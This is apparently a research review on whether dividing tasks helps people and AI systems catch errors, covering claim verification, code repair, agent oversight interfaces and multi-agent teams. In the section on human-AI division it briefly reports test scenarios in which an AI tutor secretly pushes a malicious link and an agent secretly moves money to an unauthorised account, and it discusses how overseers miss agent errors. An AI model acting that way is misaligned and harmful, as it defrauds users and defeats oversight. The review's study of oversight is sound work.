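### Matching the evidence to the part

More recent work suggests that the evidence matters as much as the splitting. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, collected 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 subclaims. When the model got evidence matched to each subclaim, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06. When it got the same full set of articles for every subclaim, splitting didn't help and often hurt. Splitting with the full set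 also failed to help on two other collections of claims, one about COVID-19.

The gain is probably an upper limit, because human annotators did much of the checking before the model started. They picked the matching evidence by marking the fewest sentences that justified their own verdict on each subclaim. A doctor who had to find the right sentence in each of 40 trial reports would not have this advantage.

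Akhter and colleagues also studied how wrong verdicts on subclaims affect the final verdict. A checker that answered "unverified" when unsure did much less damage than one that guessed. This is a practical reason to let human checkers say they can't tell, which Ought's judges could do only by giving a number near 50%.

The size of the parts also affects accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adjusted the size of subclaims to suit each checker, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 across different checkers, datasets and claim sizes. Splitting may be redundant for some models. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested numerical claims with a model that already made several attempts at each one. The attempts covered different aspects of a claim without instruction, and adding subquestions lowered accuracy, mainly because some were about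 side issues and the model followed them.

Most of the checkers in these studies were programs, so we can't infer much about people from the exact figures. But missing context causes the same problem for both, as the case of Ought's high-school activists showed.

### True parts, misleading whole

A text can mislead by leaving things out, even if every statement in it is true. Min and colleagues describe a short biography of Mary I of England that correctly explains that her father's annulment put her status in doubt, that she lost her place in the line of succession, and that her half-brother became king. It never explains how she regained her place and became queen. The biography still gets a high score because almost all its facts are right. A shorter one can score even higher, because the score ignores omissions.

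A document can also mislead by presenting true events in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this from summaries of novels and television episodes. A model broke each summary into events, shuffled them, and wrote them up as a smooth story in the new order. In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the story puts the outing first, it looks as though Amy provoked the violence, even though each event is still true.

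Zheng and colleagues measured how well a checker told true summaries from shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5 with the FActScore method, which checks one fact at a time, barely better than guessing. It scored 64.2 when it read the whole summary, which is still poor, and only 58.6 on the most lightly shuffled summaries. Zheng and colleagues then added the order of events as another item to check, and scored more than eight points higher than earlier piecewise methods.

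Other fixes also restore some of the context that splitting removes. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to each basic fact, so that the checker gets the conditions along with the statement. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) still splits claims, but rescores each piece of evidence by whether it supports the full claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that a detail missing from a part matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In the stroke review, "42 of the treated patients died" passes a check against the trial report. Adding "within 90 days" makes it fail, so the time limit has to stay with the number.

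None of these methods deals with facts the writer left out, and *The Warrant Gap* leaves the problem of such half-truths unsolved. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that a split might preserve the truth and still lose what the claim implies. These problems matter less for arithmetic. The survey describes a system that checked financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 false ones, but a company can still mislead investors with figures that are all correct.

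One approach is to turn the implication into a question. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* does this for over 1,000 political claims, with yes-or-no questions about what a politician implied as well as what they said. But the people who wrote the questions had already read a professional fact-checker's explanation, so they knew what to ask. Another approach is to compare the text with outside sources. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) presents a system that finds other news reports from the same time, compares each with every sentence of the article, and writes down any fact the article lacks, so that a person can read and judge the omission.

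The doctor can do much the same with her drug review. Suppose the write-up describes 34 of the 40 trials accurately but leaves out the other six, which found no benefit. She could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. If she looks for each trial on her list in the write-up, she will find the gap in a few minutes, as long as the search that produced the list found those six.

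## Do people catch more of an AI's mistakes when its work is divided up?

People repair an AI's faulty programs much better when the code is divided into well-chosen parts. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a study where 30 programmers spent a total of 177 hours on programs written by GPT-4, a model far behind today's. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medallists in national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones.

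### Repairing a program that is known to be wrong

Each program was written to solve a competition problem but failed some of its tests. One version was the code as GPT-4 first wrote it, usually in a single block. Another was the same code divided into functions, each with a description of its subtask. Wen and colleagues accepted a divided version only if it gave the same test outputs as the original, so dividing the code couldn't fix the bugs by itself.

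| Programs fully repaired | Original code | Divided code |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Non-experts | 9 of 30 (30%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

Each group repaired ten more programs when the code was divided, and non-experts with divided code did slightly better than experts without it. Both groups also worked faster with divided code: non-experts' programs passed an average of 68% of the tests after 12 minutes instead of 40, and experts were 2.4 times as fast.

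GPT-4 also produced the divisions, after learning from examples of which ones had helped people. To compare them, Wen and colleagues defined the *assistive value* of a divided program as

∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed after t minutes of repair) dt

Assistive value is the area under a graph of the pass rate over time. Suppose a program passes half its tests for the first 10 minutes of a 40-minute session and all of them afterwards. Its assistive value is 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 35. If people take 30 minutes to fix it instead, the value is 0.5 × 30 + 1 × 10 = 25. A way of dividing the program therefore scores well if it helps people get the program working quickly.

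Programmers first repaired programs divided in several ways and wrote down what had helped or hindered them. Wen and colleagues used these notes to pick five pairs of divisions, each with one more helpful than the other, and gave them to GPT-4 as examples. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at dividing a new program, rewrote it, and chose the version it predicted would help most.

Some of the best divisions put special cases in their own functions. In one program, two such functions handled empty piles and piles that were all the same, and programmers quickly saw that a third special case was missing. Another problem involved doors that affect one another. The divided program had one function for toggling a single door and another for toggling them all, which made it obvious that the code wrongly treated each door independently.

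These programmers had an advantage over the judges of Ought's claim trees, who each saw one step of an argument. The programmers could read the whole program and the problem it was meant to solve, so dividing the work added structure without taking away context.

### People can't tell which division will help

Two simpler ways of dividing the programs helped people less. One was a fixed rule that put every loop and if-statement into its own function. This produced the most functions and the lowest score on a standard measure of code complexity, but it didn't effectively help people repair the code. In the other, GPT-4 divided the programs using examples the researchers had written, without any record of what had helped people.

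The ranking was similar when GPT-4 tried to repair its own programs. On one set of problems, 18.3% of its programs were fully correct after it worked on the undivided code, compared with 16.7% with the fixed rule, 19.2% with the researchers' examples and 21.7% with the learned division. On a harder set, the figures were 6.3%, 7.3%, 8.3% and 12.5%, in the same order.

Programmers also guessed which of two divisions would be more useful, without repairing the code. The majority view of three programmers was right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them. So asking people whether a division looks clear is a poor way to choose one. The doctor with 40 drug trials might do better to plant a few errors in a small review and see which layout helps her find them fastest.

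Dividing the work helped much more on hard problems than on easy ones, where it made little difference. Wen and colleagues called a problem easy if non-experts took less than 25 minutes to repair the program and hard if they took more than 40. The size of the difference is uncertain, because some problems may have counted as hard only because the person who got them happened to work slowly. Someone else would then look faster on the same problem whether or not the work was divided.

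Everyone in this experiment knew the program was wrong and could submit a repair to see how many tests it passed. The experiment therefore measured how well people locate and fix errors, and gave them almost no opportunity to over-rely on the AI. Wen and colleagues also point out that they didn't test the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook.

### A division that leaves out the question

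*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested dividing up the work on questions where people weren't told whether the AI was right. The study had more than 420 participants, none recruited as experts in the subjects. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

The questions came from existing tests. Some were about long stories, some required a web search, and some were graduate-level science problems. Others were about whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously in a given conversation.

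Xu and colleagues divided only the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each one into about nine subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. If its confidence was below 80%, a person also answered that subtask, which happened for 20% of the subtasks. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

Xu and colleagues used 69 of the questions to set the rules for choosing between human and AI answers, and tested the methods on the other 122. These are the numbers of correct answers, with a majority vote where several people worked on the same question:

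| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Divided between AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Graduate science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Possible deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The search questions suited division because they required chains of facts that people could look up separately. For example, one type of question required finding out who had joined a BBC council in the year that two other events happened. GPT-5-mini had low confidence in many of these facts and sent 49% of the subtasks to people. But the gain over people working alone was only two questions out of 20.

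People contributed almost nothing to the apparently larger gain on long stories, from 6 to 10 out of 16. GPT-5-mini sent them about one subtask across all 30 story questions, and the divided method did exactly as well as the AI alone.

The deception questions went wrong at the first step, when GPT-5-mini divided them into subtasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The ten subtasks were about things like weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about things like spreadsheet columns and checking payments. None of the subtasks was to check whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. GPT-5-mini was also confident about nearly all of them, so people saw very few.

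Getting all 17 of these yes-or-no questions wrong is much worse than guessing. About a third of the conversations in the full set were honest, so a system that always answered "no" would probably have got some right. One possible explanation is that the final answers were often about the gardening instead of being a yes or a no.

The overall result also depended on these 17 questions. On the other 105, the divided method got 36 right and the AI alone got 32. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model what kind of question it is dividing, so that it creates subtasks about the assistant's behaviour. That might work for deception, but a user would have to know in advance what the subtasks were likely to leave out.

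Dividing up the work also left out a crucial step in some reasoning puzzles, much as no one was assigned to build the ambulance app's back end. In a logic puzzle, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into symbols, apparently correctly, but didn't create a subtask for solving the puzzle.

On graduate science questions, the score fell from 6 out of 12 for people alone to 1. The one question answered correctly was about a chemical synthesis that proceeded step by step. Most of the others required satisfying several technical constraints at once, which untrained participants could hardly do one piece at a time. On some questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was at least 90% on every subtask, so none went to people, and the final answer was still wrong.

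The fall may be exaggerated, though, because the correct answer to every graduate science question was the first option. Anyone who guessed and tended to pick it would have had an inflated score, although Xu and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

### Did people correct the AI?

The total number of correct answers doesn't show whether people caught the AI's mistakes. For that, the useful comparison is between questions the AI had got right by itself and those it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues also tested a method without division, in which people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This table gives the average accuracy of individual responses:

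| | People alone | People who saw two AI answers | Divided between AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing the AI's answers helped people considerably when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

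Dividing the work didn't produce this over-reliance, but it didn't help people correct the AI either. On the questions the AI had got wrong, people with divided work answered 20.5% correctly, almost the same as the 19.3% for people working alone.

Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing the work kept people from over-relying on the model because they answered subtasks without seeing its answers. But in describing their method, they write that people saw the model's proposed answer to each subtask. These statements can't both be true of the same interface. If people did see the answers, the explanation fails, and the difference may only reflect that people had less influence on the final result.

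In practice, nobody would use the divided method's answer to every question, so Xu and colleagues tested rules for choosing between that answer and the AI's own, based on how confident the AI and the people were. Across 952 test questions, the best rule scored 69.2%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The difference is about three questions, and the study was far too small to establish whether it was real.

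A perfect rule for choosing between the AI's answers and those of people working alone would have raised the score to about 78%, because the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions. But the system had no reliable way to find those questions. On the deception tests, GPT-5-mini's confidence was as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so sending people only the low-confidence parts would miss many of its errors.

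An earlier study of fact-checking had more success. According to Xu and colleagues, Rishub Jain and others found in 2025 that people were right 80.6% of the time, an AI 87.7%, and a combination of the two 89.3%. Just showing people the model's output often didn't help, and the gain depended on choosing when to involve people and what help to give them. The study covered only one kind of task, and the combination beat the AI by only 1.6 percentage points.

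### Feeling in control

Step-by-step interfaces usually let one person follow the whole task, which avoids some of the problems in that experiment. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of analysing data with GPT-4 Turbo.

In an ordinary chat, the AI did the whole analysis and people asked for changes afterwards. A stepwise version paused at each step so people could see and edit the AI's assumptions and code before it continued. A phasewise version covered the whole task at once, listing first the assumptions, then the plan, then the code.

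Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each version. The researchers had altered the data so that, without human help, the AI failed each task in all ten trial runs. For example, when asked for the best-rated Nivea products, it left out items sold under Nivea's sub-brands. Participants knew they were supposed to find such mistakes.

| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
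|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Times people said they had finished but an error remained | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks never completed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

People missed fewer errors with the stepwise version, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. The differences in time weren't significant either, and participants thought aloud as they worked, which makes timings unreliable.

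The versions differed more clearly in how people felt about them. People reported significantly more control with both divided versions and found the results easier to check. One participant felt less need to validate the final answer after inspecting every step. That is reasonable if errors are visible within the steps, but risky if they come from how the steps fit together.

In the divided versions, changing an early step made the system regenerate everything after it and discard any edits already made to later steps. Some people avoided making corrections for this reason. One wanted the system to highlight the later parts that a change would affect and leave the rest alone.

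Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap between confidence and accuracy in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They studied Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web for a person and keeps a record of its steps, with screenshots. In their last experiment, 12 employees of a technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong.

They had the ordinary record for four answers and a new display for the other four. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. The agent used GPT-5.

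| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary record or the new display. The new display's slightly higher overall score came from two fewer false alarms. The display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

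The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, and if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. A person who trusted the tick was relying on the agent to check itself. (Whether a model's written steps reflect how it actually reached its answer is a separate problem.)

Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. People probably wouldn't do that for most everyday tasks. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents another interface for following agents' work, which eight people used to look up information in the agents' records. Finding information is a useful first step, but someone can find the relevant line in a record and still not realise that it is wrong.

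### Why a sensible plan proves so little

People who wrongly accepted an agent's answer often said its process had seemed reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this most in an earlier experiment that compared three summaries of an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions.

People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list of requirements, but the list also took the longest, at about nine minutes per answer. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But it makes sense that a flowchart would hide errors in carrying out a step, since a box labelled "find the ticket price" looks the same whether or not the agent found the right price.

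In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this but still didn't get the right answer. The plan was fine, since anyone would look up both prices, multiply and subtract.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested trust in plans on a larger scale. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, for six simulated tasks such as booking a flight or exchanging currency. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

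Three of the plans had faults and three were good. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each faulty one, and 81% to 97% trusted each good one. The average was about 87% for both, so people's trust was unrelated to whether the plan was good.

To see why a plausible plan can be weak evidence, suppose an agent is right 60% of the time. Its plan looks sensible in 95% of the cases where it turns out to be right, and in 90% of the cases where it turns out to be wrong. The chance that an answer is right, given a sensible-looking plan, is then

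(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 61%

Seeing the plan should therefore raise a person's confidence by about one percentage point. Real plans may be about as uninformative, because language models are good at writing plausible plans, even for tasks they then get wrong.

The currency task shows that supervising each action carefully may not make up for a faulty plan. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. People who approved every action but couldn't edit the plan never got the task right, and neither did people who only watched. When people could edit the plan, they got it right between 10% and 13% of the time.

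A trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was good, but the assistant carried it out badly, often choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of the people who could only watch, 6% got a correct result and at least 57% trusted a wrong one. Of those who could correct each action, 23% got a correct result. Checking the steps helped, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

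People who could edit plans also made all three good ones slightly worse on average. In the alarm-setting task, 95% of people succeeded when they left everything to the assistant, compared with 75% when they could edit the plan but not the actions. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct for people who only watched and 56% for those who could edit the plan and correct the actions, which isn't a significant difference. The second group found the work more demanding and took long enough that the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes.

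He and colleagues count trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, which is a little harsh, because one of the faulty plans, for paying off a credit card, still led to the right result 78% of the time without human help. But the currency plan never led to the right result without help, and at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it also trusted it.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

People miss some errors because they decide not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when that decision is rational. In the model, a worker can do a task alone, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task from scratch.

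In one of their examples, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 65% of the time. Success is worth 8 points to the worker, and failure costs 6. Suppose that doing the task takes effort worth 2.5 points, and that using the AI is free. On average, the worker gets:

- by working alone: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 points
- by using the AI without checking: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 points

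The worker is better off using the AI, even though the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. An employer who loses more from each failure than the worker does may prefer that the worker not use it.

Checking can improve on both options, but only if it is cheap enough. Its net value to the worker is

(1 − a) × ((b + l) × w − c) × q − v

Here a and w are the chances that the AI and the worker are right, b is the benefit of success, l is the loss from failure, and c is the effort of doing the task. The check catches a share q of the AI's errors and takes effort v. In the example, redoing a task that the AI got wrong is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 points. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so a check that catches half of the AI's errors is worth 0.35 × 8 × 0.5 = 1.4 points before subtracting the effort of checking.

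If that check takes 1.5 points of effort, the worker skips it and the success rate is 65%. If it takes 1 point, the worker does it and the success rate rises to 78%. Dividing the work well could produce this gain, either by making the check easier or by helping the worker catch more errors with the same effort. But a poor division could lead the worker to skip the check by adding more to read.

People also have less reason to check a better AI. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, the same check would be worth only 0.2 points. Checking less is sensible for the worker, but it makes the remaining errors more likely to be missed.

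Huang and colleagues prove that small changes can cause sudden shifts in what workers do. For example, suppose a worker can't spot the AI's errors but needs only 1 point of effort to do the task. Working alone is worth 3.5 points to the worker. When the AI is right 67% of the time, using it is worth slightly less, so the worker does every task alone and gets 75% right. If the AI improves to 68%, the worker hands over every task and the success rate drops to 68%.

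People don't make these calculations precisely, but the incentives in experiments can be just as weak. Participants in a study by He and colleagues earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. At the study's hourly rate, five pence pays for about 22 seconds of work, and comparing an itinerary with a list of seven places to visit can easily take longer.

Participants in the studies of browser agents also described skipping checks. One expected to check only some of the requirements because there would be too many to go through. Another noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website while it worked on the aquarium question. The participant recognized that this defeated the purpose, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

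## Do AI systems make fewer errors when they divide the work themselves?

If people often skip the check, they depend on the AI being right. In 2022, researchers introduced two prompting methods that divide problems into parts to make models more accurate. Both can handle a toy problem such as joining the last letters of "river", "stone" and "cloud".

With *least-to-most prompting*, by Denny Zhou and colleagues, the model lists easier versions of the problem and solves them in order. To join the last letters of "river", "stone" and "cloud", it works out that the first two words give "re", then adds the "d" from "cloud". With *decomposed prompting*, by Tushar Khot and colleagues, one prompt directs the work by sending each operation to a separate prompt or an ordinary program. For the same task, one of these splits the list into words, another finds the last letter of a word, and a third joins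 the letters. With either method, a person can check every intermediate result.

Models now do much of this dividing inside a single response. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On school mathematics problems, the model got 33% right when it answered directly and 93% when it wrote out its steps first. Planning in one request and carrying out the plan in others gave 92%, which was no better than writing out the steps in a single response. Separate requests helped more when the task was to write a story containing the answers to five trivia questions. Writing out steps raised that score from 46.5 to 49.6, while planning separate subtasks and running the independent ones in parallel raised it to 64.3.

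More recent "reasoning" models write long chains of steps without being prompted, so users get the benefit on mathematics without any design work. But those steps are for the model's own use. As Reppert and colleagues pointed out, a person may be able to read them and still be unable to verify that the answer depended on them.

### Crowd workflows without the crowd

*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes crowdsourcing workflows that students rebuilt with language models in place of crowd workers. The models could do some of the workers' jobs, but their performance varied with the skills each subtask needed and with how well the designer understood what models can do.

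After reviewing 107 papers, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three workflows: Soylent's method for shortening text, one that sorts items into categories, and one that writes stories. Raters preferred the stories from the divided workflow to stories from a single prompt. This is weak evidence about reliability because the divided workflow made many requests instead of one, and the raters judged stories rather than counting errors.

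A model's answers to the same request vary less than a crowd's. In the story workflow, the model relied more on explicit instructions to produce varied ideas than the human crowd had. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that models have a limited ability to validate their own work. A new request to the same model may therefore be a poor substitute for Soylent's separate verifiers.

### One agent or a team?

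Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* and later expanded it. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four types of team, on up to six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations.

In an *independent* team, three agents work separately and the system strings their results together without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a manager divides the task among three agents and checks what they send back. A *decentralised* team debates over several rounds, and a *hybrid* team has both a manager and direct messages between agents. These are the average success rates for a single agent and two of the team types:

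| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

(The first three figures for independent teams are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues published.) In relative terms, results ranged from 80.8% better for centralised teams on financial analysis to 70% worse for independent teams on crafting. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

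The agents' logs suggest why the tasks differed. A single agent doing financial analysis went through its sources one after another and didn't cover enough of them. A centralised team gave regulation and news to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, and none of the three had to wait for the others.

Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Since each action depends on the one before, dividing them only added messages. A person could easily follow both of these divisions, but only one helped.

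Most of the gain on financial analysis may not have come from dividing the work. Centralised teams gained 28 percentage points. Independent teams gained 20, although they had no manager to divide the task and each agent apparently attempted all of it.

The teams also seem to have used more computing. Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal budgets, but their settings allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45 (three agents, five rounds and three steps per round). They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. If those figures are right, the teams used about three times as many tokens, because the two had almost the same average success rate.

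*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a useful rule for comparing a team with a single system when their resources differ. A gain for the team counts only if the single system had at least as many resources, while a loss counts if the single system had no more. By this rule, the team's loss on crafting counts, but its gain on financial analysis remains unproven.

The same paper audits nine studies of AI teams. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt by one model. When the model could make several attempts and combine them, the team's lead disappeared or reversed in 53 of those comparisons.

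### What does "17 times" count?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. The 17.2 figure can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed 53% of the time on average and even a team that failed every task would not have doubled that rate.

The figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The 17.2 is also hard to interpret because agents in an independent team don't coordinate at all, and the paper reports zero coordination failures for them.

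The explanation for the difference between the teams is still plausible. In an independent team, a mistake by one agent goes straight into the combined answer, while a manager in a centralised team reads the agents' work first and can compare it with the rest of the task. This seems to help most with context loss, where agents overlook something already established, which occurred at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But the amplification figure did not predict success once the analysis included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.66).

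### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They got this figure from an equation fitted to all 260 combinations. The part that concerns team size is

(0.040 − 0.236 × s) × (size of the team, on a logarithmic scale)

Here s is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Adding agents helps when the bracket is positive. The bracket reaches zero at s = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%.

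There is an obvious reason to expect some ceiling, since an agent that is usually right leaves little to improve, while messages still use up tokens and can introduce mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can do this. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the share of agents who are right is above

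a / (a + b)

If 20% of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one in each round (a = 20%), and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one (b = 10%), the share of agents who are right moves toward 67%. A team that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but a team that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The model unrealistically assumes that an agent's chance of switching doesn't depend on how many of the others are right, but it shows how the same discussion could help a weak team and harm a strong one.

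The evidence for a ceiling at exactly 45% is weaker. The 0.040 in the equation is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true ceiling could be well above or below 45%. All the data come from six sets of tasks, and results on the same set tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that represents the ceiling was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The term that remained significant shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does well, although Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding. Office tasks are also an exception to the ceiling, since debating teams succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 63% for single agents.

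Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, because each agent's share of the budget is too small to use them well. But the term they cite, efficiency multiplied by the number of tools, seems to suggest the opposite. Its coefficient is negative, and single agents were the most efficient systems, which implies that single agents lose some of their advantage as tools are added. This term wasn't significant either after the same adjustment.

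The full equation explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373) on combinations left out of the fitting. An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% (R² = 0.360), so the detailed measurements of coordination added almost nothing. The full equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations left out, but these came from the same six sets of tasks as the combinations used for fitting.

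It did worse on three newer models, which Kim and colleagues tested on web research. The equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, and it was best for none. These were the actual results:

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The model that did best alone gained the least, as expected if it had less room to improve. But the best of the four teams was chosen after the results were known, which makes teams look better than they would in practice, and GPT-5.2 gained only three questions out of about 100.

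### When the system writes its own plan

Users often let the AI decide how to divide a task. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design their own teams of AI agents with a single model that answered each question five times, with the final answer chosen by majority vote. On tests of science, mathematics, programming and web research, voting usually matched or beat the teams, some of which cost ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better.

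Many of the teams divided the work only in name. One system gave its agents specialist roles, but with GPT-5 they agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions. In a separate test, calling every agent an "assistant" worked slightly better than giving them specialities. Another system searched for the best workflow, and half of its 14 final designs repeated one prompt three times and combined the answers. Such a team has no separate subtasks to check, even though a diagram of it, with a labelled box for each expert, would look like a human-understandable decomposition.

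Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. The system gets 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by several investors, and must work out who could first (or last) have reached a given profit. They also wrote a plan for the task themselves. One model turns the question into a structured list of what to find. For each investor, another model extracts the relevant prices and another does the calculations. An ordinary program runs these steps and then compares the investors.

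GPT-5 reached 96.5% accuracy with this plan, compared with 57.0% with voting, at a similar cost. The best automatic system added only 6 points, at 1.9 times the cost.

This is strong evidence that dividing work well can help a great deal. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the division, because the plan also told the models how to solve the problem and had a program make the final comparison. A fairer test would give a single model the same instructions and program. The designers also wrote the task and the plan, so they knew exactly which steps the task needed.

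*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives a theoretical reason why an automatic division may do harm. If one agent works from the full context C and passes on a message M, then M can't contain more information about the right answer Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An agent that sees only a summary can do no better than an ideal agent that sees everything. In their experiments, Tran and Kiela gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens. With a limit of 10,000, a single agent averaged 42.6%. Systems that divided the question did worse, averaging 38.7% when agents took the steps in order and 39.9% when they worked on subtasks in parallel. A debate in which every agent saw the whole question reached 42.0%, so the loss seems to come more from dividing the question than from using several agents.

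Real models do not use their whole context perfectly, though. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* points out that such proofs assume an agent's accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how much text is in its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, the step-by-step system did better than the single agent.

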